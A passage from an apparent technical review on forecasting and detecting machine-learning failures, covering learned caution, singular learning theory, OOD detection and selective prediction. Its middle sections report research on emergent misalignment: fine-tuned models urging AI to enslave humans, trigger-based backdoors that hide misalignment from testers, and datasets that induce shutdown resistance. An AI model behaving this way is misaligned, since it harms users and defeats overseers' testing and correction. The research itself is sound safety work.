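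Excluding dangerous hypotheses is a form of failure prediction, since someone has to recognise a bad rule before it does harm. Exclusion could also remove the true rule by mistake, leaving the learner no better off than a KWIK learner whose list omits that rule.

### Caution as a learned behaviour

An advantage of Dewey's proposal is that engineers can start on it with existing methods. But the system would still learn when to be cautious from examples, and those examples would also underspecify the rule it should learn.

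Suppose engineers add a caution signal to the tank detector and train it on photographs they consider unfamiliar, such as night scenes, snow and blurred images. The signal could fit all of these by responding to darkness, whiteness and blur. A tank under cloud looks much like the empty cloudy forests in the original training data, so the signal would stay off and the detector would output "no tank".

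Dewey could reply that caution does not have to be precise. An unnecessary question wastes a little of someone's time, while a missed tank may get people killed, so engineers can set the signal to trigger far too many questions. Dewey also quotes Christiano's argument that a system needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. This argument works well for decisions that are plainly terrible once described, but less well when the system has misread the situation and the decision looks routine.

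Tests on situations absent from the training data of both the detector and its caution signal would help settle the matter. The relevant sample size is the number of kinds of situation, however many photographs there are of each. If engineers tried 30 new kinds and the signal responded to all of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10% of kinds. This conclusion also assumes that the 30 are a random sample of the kinds the system will encounter, but in practice they are the kinds somebody thought of.

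Proponents of a theory of what the signal had learned could test it by predicting when the signal will give no warning. One commenter on Dewey's essay wanted similar tests for all safety theory, and promised to pay more attention to papers that propose an experiment that could prove them wrong.

### What singular learning theory measures

A more recent research programme studies trained networks instead of ideal reasoners. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that patterns in the training data shape the algorithms and representations a network develops, which in turn determine how it behaves on new inputs. Most methods for aligning models change only the effective training data, so they control this internal structure indirectly. Developers can predict a model's average test loss from its size and the amount of training, but unlike chemical engineers,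 they do not know the exact properties of what they are making.

The programme's main mathematical tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures the complexity of a solution, meaning a particular setting of the network's weights. Around a solution, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to the tolerance raised to the power λ.

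In a network with two weights, λ is 1 if the loss rises with the square of a change in either weight. Making the loss tolerance 100 times tighter then leaves a hundredth of the volume. If one of the weights has no effect on the loss, λ is ½, and the same tightening leaves a tenth of the volume. The second solution takes less precision to specify, so it counts as simpler.

The theory then predicts which solution a Bayesian learner will favour. Such a learner weighs every setting of the weights by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. After *n* training examples, each solution has an approximate cost, and the learner favours the lower one:

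cost = *n* × (average loss) + λ × ln *n*

Suppose that a simple solution has an average loss 0.01 higher than an accurate one, but a λ 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution's higher loss counts 10 against it, while its lower λ counts 69 in its favour, so the learner strongly favours it. The two effects balance at about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the learner favours the accurate solution.

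So a learner can prefer the wrong rule even when the data show that it is wrong, and can switch to the right one as data accumulate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the simple solution is misaligned and the developers wanted the complex one. The tank problem is worse because the two rules have equal losses and differ only in λ, so more photographs of the same kind would strengthen the learner's preference for the simpler rule.

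The results so far are mostly about how networks develop. Small language models first learn which words tend to follow each other, then longer sequences, and then structures such as nested brackets, and researchers studying these stages have found the theory a useful guide. This is still far from predicting a particular failure. λ is one number for a whole solution, so it can indicate that one network is simpler than another, but not how either will classify a tank under cloud. Another limitation is that the formula describes Bayesian learners, while engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step and may end at a different solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and that the mathematical connection between internal structure and generalisation still needs to be worked out.

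Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, doubts that deep learning needs much new theory. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Wilson argues that supposedly puzzling results, such as good performance from networks with more weights than training examples, also occur in simpler models and follow from long-established mathematics. A network can be capable of representing a vast range of rules and still generalise well if it has a soft preference for simple ones. A standard bound of the kind Wilson relies on covers any rule that takes *b* bits to write down. With 95% confidence after *n* examples,

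true error ≤ training error + √((*b* ln 2 + ln 20) / 2*n*)

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples perfectly should therefore be wrong on at most about 6% of new ones. We can apply this bound without looking inside the network, but it covers only new examples from the training distribution. Wilson may well be right about why networks do well on familiar kinds of input, but the bound would still not distinguish the "sunshine" rule from the "tank" rule.

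### Emergent misalignment

Work on language models has since shown how badly expert intuition about generalisation can fail. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of about 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The fine-tuned model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In one exchange described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model replied that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuned model gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure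 code*.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the team behind this finding had not predicted it but found it by chance. Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate the results, and they found them highly surprising, according to the team's account in Boing Boing (2025). A rating of surprise is weaker evidence than a forecast, since the person giving it has already read a description of the result, but it does suggest that few specialists expected anything like it.

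The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. These models became strongly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance, also produced it. Training on correct answers in the same domains did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

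One of their comparisons bears on Dewey's hope for learned caution. They fine-tuned both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version without safety training, and found that safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the models became. When they instead used reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, the safety-trained models became substantially less misaligned than the others. Caution learned earlier thus survived reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning, and this would have been hard to predict.

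The OpenAI team then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and, out of 2.1 million internal features, identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In some cases the feature showed that a training procedure was causing misalignment before the model's sampled answers did. This is probably the best evidence that knowledge of internal structure can give early warning, although the warning comes only once training has begun. In the insecure-code case, 200 harmless examples were enough to fully suppress the misalignment.

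Now that researchers know about emergent misalignment, they can expect it to occur, but its size is much harder to predict. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 26.8% of cases after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance data and 27.3% after sports data. In *Position* (2026), training on harmless but unusual preferences produced rates of 4.5% and 5.9%. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early avoided it in most cases. The studies used different questions and graders, so their rates are only roughly comparable.

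*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when researchers applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training, some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after very few good examples, but much of this recovery depended on the length of the responses and largely disappeared when the researchers equalised the lengths. Models with the same overall misalignment rate on the eight questions that Betley's team used can also misbehave in quite different ways, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), so the rate alone may not show what has gone wrong.

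### Weird generalization

Later in 2025, Betley and colleagues described "weird generalization", in which the training data look innocent, whereas insecure code is recognisably bad. They trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave in other contexts as though it were living in the 19th century. In another experiment, they added 90 harmless biographical facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a favourite composer, to the training data, and the trained model identified itself as him. According to the summary of Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Evans, such data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

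An auditor who reads the examples one at a time finds nothing to object to, because the effect depends on what the examples have in common. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to work out what ten failures at sunset share, but the auditor must also guess which shared property the model will learn.

After releasing its commercial model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

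### Forecasting side effects from the training data

Several groups tried in 2026 to predict such effects before training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked which prompts would draw bad answers from a model after harmful fine-tuning. They ran 822 prompts and the training data through the original model and measured how far its internal activity on each prompt was from the average for the training data. Then they fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for evil. Prompts closer to the training data tended to draw more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it was only −0.07, so the result was not simply due to some prompts inviting evil answers even from the original model.

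The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method predicts, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from whichever layer of each network gave the best result. The method also assumes that the training data are harmful. It predicts where misalignment will appear, so a developer would still need another way to predict whether it will appear at all.

Li, Dai and colleagues argue that their results count against explaining misalignment by an evil persona. Rewriting the training content in a different format, such as medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they extracted an internal "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Wang and colleagues, however, found one persona feature active in all their misaligned models. The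 two accounts imply different forecasts for a new dataset. Misalignment should spread widely whatever the format of the data if a general persona causes it, but should fade on prompts unlike the training data if it depends on similarity to that data.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that averages a model's internal representations of the training data and feeds the average into the untrained model to see how its behaviour shifts. In a test called Panda, the method predicted that one model would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast was far too low but still useful as a warning, because simpler methods that searched the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no change.

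Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the largest test of forecasting so far, in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, a forecaster estimated the probability that training would meaningfully increase that failure mode. Without a forecast, developers learn this only after training, by auditing the model or replaying real conversations with it.

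In their best forecaster, an AI auditor first samples the dataset and writes a report on any corrupting patterns. The report is then used to score how coherently the data push a model towards the failure in question, and how strongly they push it towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical model combines these two scores with how often the failure appeared after other training runs and how often the target model already showed it. Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster only to weaker models, then tested it on the five most capable models and on datasets not used in the fitting.

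The table measures performance by AUROC and Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen case in which the failure increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and lower is better. The failure increased in about 22% of test cases, so a constant forecast of 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17.

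| Forecasting method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast of 22% | 0.5 | about 0.17 |
| Inkling, an open model, without special training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| The staged forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Leading models did little better than chance when simply asked for a forecast, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effects of training on themselves scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well when given the four signals, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that the constant forecast would have had a better Brier score. On a version of the test in which the failure increased in exactly half the cases, the staged forecaster was right 69.7% of the time.

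That is clearly better than chance, but a developer who relied on it would still be wrong about three times in ten on such a test. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, a proxy for behaviour in open conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the retrained models did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in simulated conversations was unclear.

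Ye and colleagues deliberately made the task harder by running an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but produce an unexpected behaviour. They collected 6,575 such datasets across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving. Each dataset had about 150 examples, and the search tested them on a small language model. 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models tried, compared with 53% of the most surprising datasets.

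Machine learning researchers then read a selection of 64 datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours they expected each one to induce. After excluding participants who failed an attention check, Ye and colleagues had 168 predictions from 21 people. A choice counted as correct if the dataset induced that behaviour at all, and many datasets induced several, so guessing would succeed half the time. The participants were right in 63% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%.

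Both figures are less impressive given the paper's finding that 67% of these datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. A person who gave that answer every time would have scored higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave this answer when it did not name the behaviour a dataset was built to produce. Under stricter scoring, which counts only the intended behaviour, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore still has an advantage, and it is larger relative to chance than the headline figures suggest. Because the search selected datasets for being hard to predict, developers cannot use these rates to estimate how often an ordinary dataset will have a surprising effect.

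Both benchmarks give the forecaster a list of failures to consider, 16 in one and eight in the other. Developers have no such list, and there are too many possible side effects to check one by one. Ye and colleagues also tried an open version of the task, in which an AI auditor read a dataset and named four possible side effects without being given a list. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the behaviour the data had been built to produce.

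## Warning signals from uncertain or unfamiliar inputs

A developer who could not forecast a model's failures before training can still monitor the model in use. A network produces other numbers along with each answer, and a program can turn these into a warning signal for that input without anyone listing the possible failures first. But the signal can catch a failure only if those numbers differ when the model is wrong.

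### The highest class probability

An image classifier usually computes a raw score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest warning signal is the highest probability the model assigns to any class, with an alarm whenever it falls below a cutoff. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three classes give a highest probability of about 94%, while scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, which are closer together, give only about 51%.

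Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a classifier's highest softmax probability as a baseline score for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed that the score was useful for images, text and speech.

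Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that the probability is misleading when read on its own, because it can be high for wrong answers. It may still rank correct answers above wrong ones. If a model gives 99% to all its correct answers and 90% to all its wrong ones, the 90% is far too high, but a cutoff at 95% would separate the two groups perfectly.

Softmax also makes the probabilities add up to 100% over the classes the designers listed. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to divide that 100% between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an aeroplane, and it may assign nearly all of it to one class.

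### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise abstains or hands over to a person. Write *g*(*x*) for the confidence score and τ for the cutoff. Two quantities describe the result, where F is again the failure region:

coverage = P(*g*(*x*) ≥ τ)

risk = P(*x* ∈ F | *g*(*x*) ≥ τ)

Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and the cutoff flags 150 inputs, including 80 of those 100.

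| | Flagged for a person | Answered by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Model right | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and a warning score flags 150 of those inputs, including 80 of the errors. Coverage, the share of inputs not flagged, is 85%, and the error rate on those inputs is 20/850, or about 2.4%, down from 10% overall. Flagging 150 inputs at random would leave the error rate at 10% on average. A perfect warning score would catch all 100 errors with only 100 flags.

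The model was confident on the 20 remaining errors, so no one checks them. A higher cutoff would catch some of them, but a person would have to check more inputs for each error caught. If flagging another 150 inputs caught 10 more errors, the risk would fall to 10/700, or 1.4%, while the person's workload would double. Because the best cutoff depends on the application, researchers often plot risk against coverage for every cutoff and compare methods by the area under this curve. The area is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

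Making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy better on average does not necessarily improve this trade-off. Temperature scaling, a common way to do this, divides all the raw scores by one constant. With two classes, it cannot change how the inputs rank by confidence. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), temperature scaling made confidence much more accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, but did not improve the choice of which inputs to accept.

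The same paper tested selective classifiers on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. Under shifts like this one, the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". The 2.4% in the example would therefore hold only for the mix of inputs on which it was measured.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The models in an ensemble usually differ only in their random seeds. They may disagree when the training data do not determine the answer for an input, so their disagreement can serve as a warning.

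Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, can separate this disagreement from ordinary ambiguity. If two models each give "tank" a probability of 50%, their average is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, with the same entropy. The difference appears in the individual models, whose entropy is 1 bit each in the first case but only about 0.08 bits in the second. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of the average gives 0 bits of disagreement for the first pair and about 0.92 for the second:

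disagreement = entropy of the average − average of the entropies

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that ensembles improved the order in which a classifier accepted inputs on CIFAR-100. But the members of an ensemble barely disagree when a shared inductive bias leads them all to the same wrong rule, as with the 50 "sunshine" networks.

### Distance from the training data

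The layers of a network before its final one convert an input into a list of numbers called features, and the final layer computes the class scores from them. If an input's features lie far from those of the training examples, the input may be unfamiliar. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the input's features *e*(*x*) with the average features μ_c of each class *c* and takes the closest class:

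*d*(*x*) = min_c (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Moving 2 units along the first adds 2²/2² = 1 to the distance, while moving 2 units along the second adds 2²/0.5² = 16, because a change of that size is much more unusual for the second feature.

How well Mahalanobis distance works depends on which features the network learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. A network that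 had learned to detect only sunshine would presumably have the same trouble with a photo of a tank under cloud, because the photo's features would be close to those of the empty cloudy forests.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs would not be a test for wrong answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, illustrate this with a classifier trained to tell apes from bears. All four combinations can occur:

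| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a bear, labelled "bear" | An ordinary photograph of an ape, labelled "bear" |
| Unfamiliar input | A kind of ape absent from the training data, labelled "ape" | A meerkat, labelled "bear" |

An out-of-distribution detector should flag unfamiliar inputs, while a failure detector should flag inputs the model gets wrong. An out-of-distribution detector used to predict failure would therefore reject a correct answer when the model recognizes a new kind of ape as an ape, and would miss the error when the model mislabels an ordinary one.

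Suppose that 200 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and that half of the model's 100 errors fall among them. A perfect out-of-distribution detector flags all 200, including 150 that the model answers correctly. The other 800 inputs still contain 50 errors, an error rate of about 6.3%. The imperfect confidence score in the earlier example flagged fewer inputs and left an error rate of 2.4%.

Jaeger and colleagues found that four research fields were testing failure detection separately, so no one had compared their closely related methods directly. They tested the methods with one protocol, which covered ordinary test data, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. None of the published methods outperformed the model's highest class probability as a confidence score across a realistic range of failures.

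The table shows some of their results for a vision transformer, one type of network, as the average risk over all levels of coverage. The dropout column uses a substitute for an ensemble that requires training only one network. It runs that network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities.

| Test | Highest probability | Highest probability with dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
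|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary test | 8.6% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, with new classes | 26.7% | 16.3% | 36.0% |
| Tissue images from new hospitals | 6.3% | 30.4% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 7.6% | 15.8% |
| House-number classifier, with photographs of animals and vehicles | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

Distance was best only in the last test, where the unfamiliar inputs had nothing to do with the task. Dropout greatly improved results on new classes of wildlife but made them much worse on the tissue images. These differences don't reflect ranking alone, because the risk also includes the classifier's own accuracy, which dropout can change. Jaeger and colleagues also found no clear benefit in separating disagreement from ambiguity. The measure meant for unfamiliar inputs did no better on them than the measure meant for ambiguous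 ones.

Their study also showed that rounding can easily weaken a sound signal. With computers' default 32-bit numbers, many very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs, this reduced the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.949 to 0.859. Storing the numbers with 64 bits restored the AUROC.

### The 2025 case against out-of-distribution detection

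Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no adjustment can make an ordinary classifier reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. Class probabilities measure uncertainty about which known class applies, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are, but neither gives the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

Many ImageNet photographs in their experiments contain objects from several of the collection's 1,000 classes, which makes a classifier uncertain even though the images are familiar. The probability-based signals separated such images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, produced the same uncertainty as familiar images. Across 14 models, cutoffs that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

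Several proposed remedies have the same weakness. One trains the classifier with an extra "other" class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another remedy trains the classifier to be uncertain on a large set of images from outside the known classes. In their test, this lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of those known classes, which the classifier should have handled normally.

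A model of how common each input is among familiar inputs may not reliably identify unfamiliar ones, because two equally rare inputs can differ greatly in how common they are among unfamiliar inputs. For example, if familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, then the inputs 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But 2 is about 7.4 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while −2 is about 1/400 as common. A developer with data only on familiar inputs cannot calculate either ratio.

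Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that ensembles become less useful as data accumulate. With unlimited data the members would agree completely, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. The argument holds when the data determine the model's weights, as in their demonstration, which fitted a single linear layer to three classes. It is less convincing for underspecified problems. More photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty forests under cloud would never eliminate any of the four rules that fit the tank photographs, so the members of an ensemble that contained all four would still disagree, although it is difficult to get training to produce all four.

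The argument is strongest against the claim that these signals recognise unfamiliarity, and it matters less to someone who wants to catch errors. Flagging a familiar image that contains several objects is useful, for example, because the classifier may well name the wrong one. But a classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane "dog" has failed whether the aim is to recognise unfamiliarity or to catch errors, and the paper gives good reasons why the classifier's own numbers may not reveal this failure.

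### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs in general from training data that covers only known classes. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

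In their setup, a learner receives *n* examples from the known classes. In use, an unknown fraction π of inputs belongs to other classes. The learner must choose a rule from a fixed family *H*, and each rule either names a known class or outputs "unknown". A situation *D* consists of the known inputs, the unknown inputs and π, and R_D(*h*) is the expected loss of rule *h* in that situation. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if one algorithm, which turns *n* examples into a rule *h_n*, satisfies the following for every *D* in the set:

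E[R_D(*h_n*)] − inf over *h* in *H* of R_D(*h*) ≤ ε(*n*), where ε(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

With enough data, the algorithm must come close to the best rule in the family, at the same rate in every situation.

If every possible situation is allowed, detecting unknown inputs is not learnable for any family with at least two ways of dividing inputs into known and unknown. This is because known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose that 20% of known inputs and 20% of unknown inputs are identical grey blurs. If 1% of inputs in use are unknown, accepting the blurs causes errors on 0.2% of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 19.8%. If 99% are unknown, the two figures swap. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose well in both.

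Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection is still not learnable over all situations without overlap when three conditions hold:

1. For every input, some rule in the family outputs "unknown".
2. The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible way.
3. There is no limit to how many inputs a rule in the family can accept as known.

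Neural networks of a fixed size usually have a finite VC dimension, so some sets of known inputs have a boundary too intricate for any of these networks to follow exactly. The best approximation depends on where the unknown inputs lie, and the training data contain no information about that.

The theorems allow detection to be learned in some cases. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible versions, so the result has little practical use. A more useful result applies when a developer works with a limited number of known datasets and the inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each dataset, the family contains a single rule that is nearly the best possible both on the known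 inputs and on every kind of unknown input that might turn up. Fang and colleagues expect this compatibility condition to be realistic when unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) no longer requires a uniform rate and lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. Several of the negative results then become positive, although some situations without overlap remain unlearnable. A developer in one of the newly positive cases could eventually succeed, but would not know in advance how much data was enough.

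These worst-case results concern a single algorithm meant to handle all situations, so a detector built for fog on one type of camera may still work. But a developer who buys a general-purpose detector of unfamiliar inputs is relying on an assumption about what those inputs will look like.

### PAGER

Some models predict a number instead of a class, such as a temperature or the angle of a robot's joint. In *PAGER*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2023) show that such models can have a high risk of error even when their uncertainty is low. One of their test functions equals *x*² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it equals *x*² − 20. A model with no training examples in that range would tend to continue the curve and predict about 6.25 at *x* = 2.5, where the true value is −13.75. Its uncertainty is low in much of the range because the curve on either side looks simple.

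PAGER adds a second score. It uses a training method called anchoring, which represents an input *x* as a pair: a training example *r*, called the anchor, and the difference *x* − *r*. The model learns to give the same prediction whichever anchor it receives. For a new input, PAGER computes two quantities:

1. It predicts the value at *x* from many different anchors. The spread of these predictions is the uncertainty.
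2. It reverses the roles and uses *x* as the anchor to predict the values at training examples, whose true values are known. The largest error is the non-conformity score. In practice about 100 training examples are enough.

PAGER then sorts a batch of inputs by each score into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter, and combines them into four levels of risk:

| Uncertainty | Non-conformity low or moderate | Non-conformity high |
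|---|---|---|
| Low | Similar to training data | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

Thiagarajan and colleagues counted how many inputs in the two safest levels had errors in the largest fifth. On four simple functions, this missed-failure rate was between 5.4% and 14.5% with uncertainty alone. Adding the reversed prediction lowered it on every function, from 11.8% to 2.4% in one case but only from 6.0% to 5.6% on the function with the gap. A more elaborate version of the score did better on two functions and worse on the other two.

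Because the levels are relative to the batch, about a quarter of the inputs fall into the lowest uncertainty group even if the model is wrong on all of them. PAGER can therefore help someone decide which inputs to check first, but its levels alone don't show that any are safe. According to LLNL, the US national laboratory where researchers developed PAGER, one planned use is in large simulations where a learned model replaces part of the physics code. When PAGER signals a failure, the simulation will run the real physics code for that step, so a false alarm only adds computing time.

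### Recent comparisons of detectors

The highest class probability is still hard to beat ten years after its introduction. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 20 detectors on five ImageNet classifiers under 77 shifts: 15 types of image corruption at five strengths each, a set of unusually difficult natural photographs, and a set of artistic renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct from incorrect predictions on three of the classifiers.

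| Detector | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY, the paper's own method | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On the first classifier, both distance measures did worse than guessing. Shin and Kim explain that distance in the full feature space mostly measures how clearly an input belongs to a class, which the highest probability already captures. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training example of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the highest probability into percentiles, *s_r* and *s_m*, and combines them:

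*S* = *w* ln *s_m* + (1 − *w*) ln *s_r*

The researchers tuned the weight *w* on ordinary data and got values between 0.70 and 0.95, so the score depends mostly on the highest probability. With *w* = 0.9, an input at the 50th percentile on probability but the 1st percentile on distance gets the same score as one at about the 34th percentile on both.

CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of the highest probability in 379 of 385 combinations of classifier and shift, and was never lower by more than 0.0002. The gains were small, less than 0.001 on ViT-B/16 and about 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4, and were largest where the highest probability worked worst. CANARY cannot flag an input that is typical of the wrong class, because both the probability and the distance look normal.

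Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores and also found that simple probability scores were best for ordinary errors. For unfamiliar inputs, the best kind of score depended on the network and on how far the inputs were from the training data. They also tried to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from the geometry of its features. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, this reduced the shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single score. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned vision transformers, it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. A developer may therefore have to choose a detector without knowing how the inputs will change or which detector suits the model.

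### Disagreement with a differently built model

A classifier can be confidently wrong when an input looks typical of the wrong class, and catching such an error probably requires information from outside the classifier. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from models trained on language. A large language model lists the attributes that should matter for each class. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, then helps build a second version of the classifier whose features match those attributes. When the two versions disagree, DECIDER flags a likely failure. It also removes attributes to find which ones account for the disagreement, so it can explain the disagreement in words.

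For tanks, the list might include tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, but not sunshine. The second version could then label a tank under a cloudy sky "tank" while the original labels it "no tank". This disagreement would reveal an error that 50 ordinary networks all made. Subramanyam and colleagues tested the method on misleading correlations, rare classes, corrupted images and new settings, and it detected failures better than the alternatives they tried.

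The method depends on words being able to describe what matters, which is plausible for tanks but much less so for a subtle texture in a tissue sample. The second version also reuses the original's visual features, so if training had removed nearly all information about shape, the attributes might have little to match.

### VLA-TUG and calibrated early warnings

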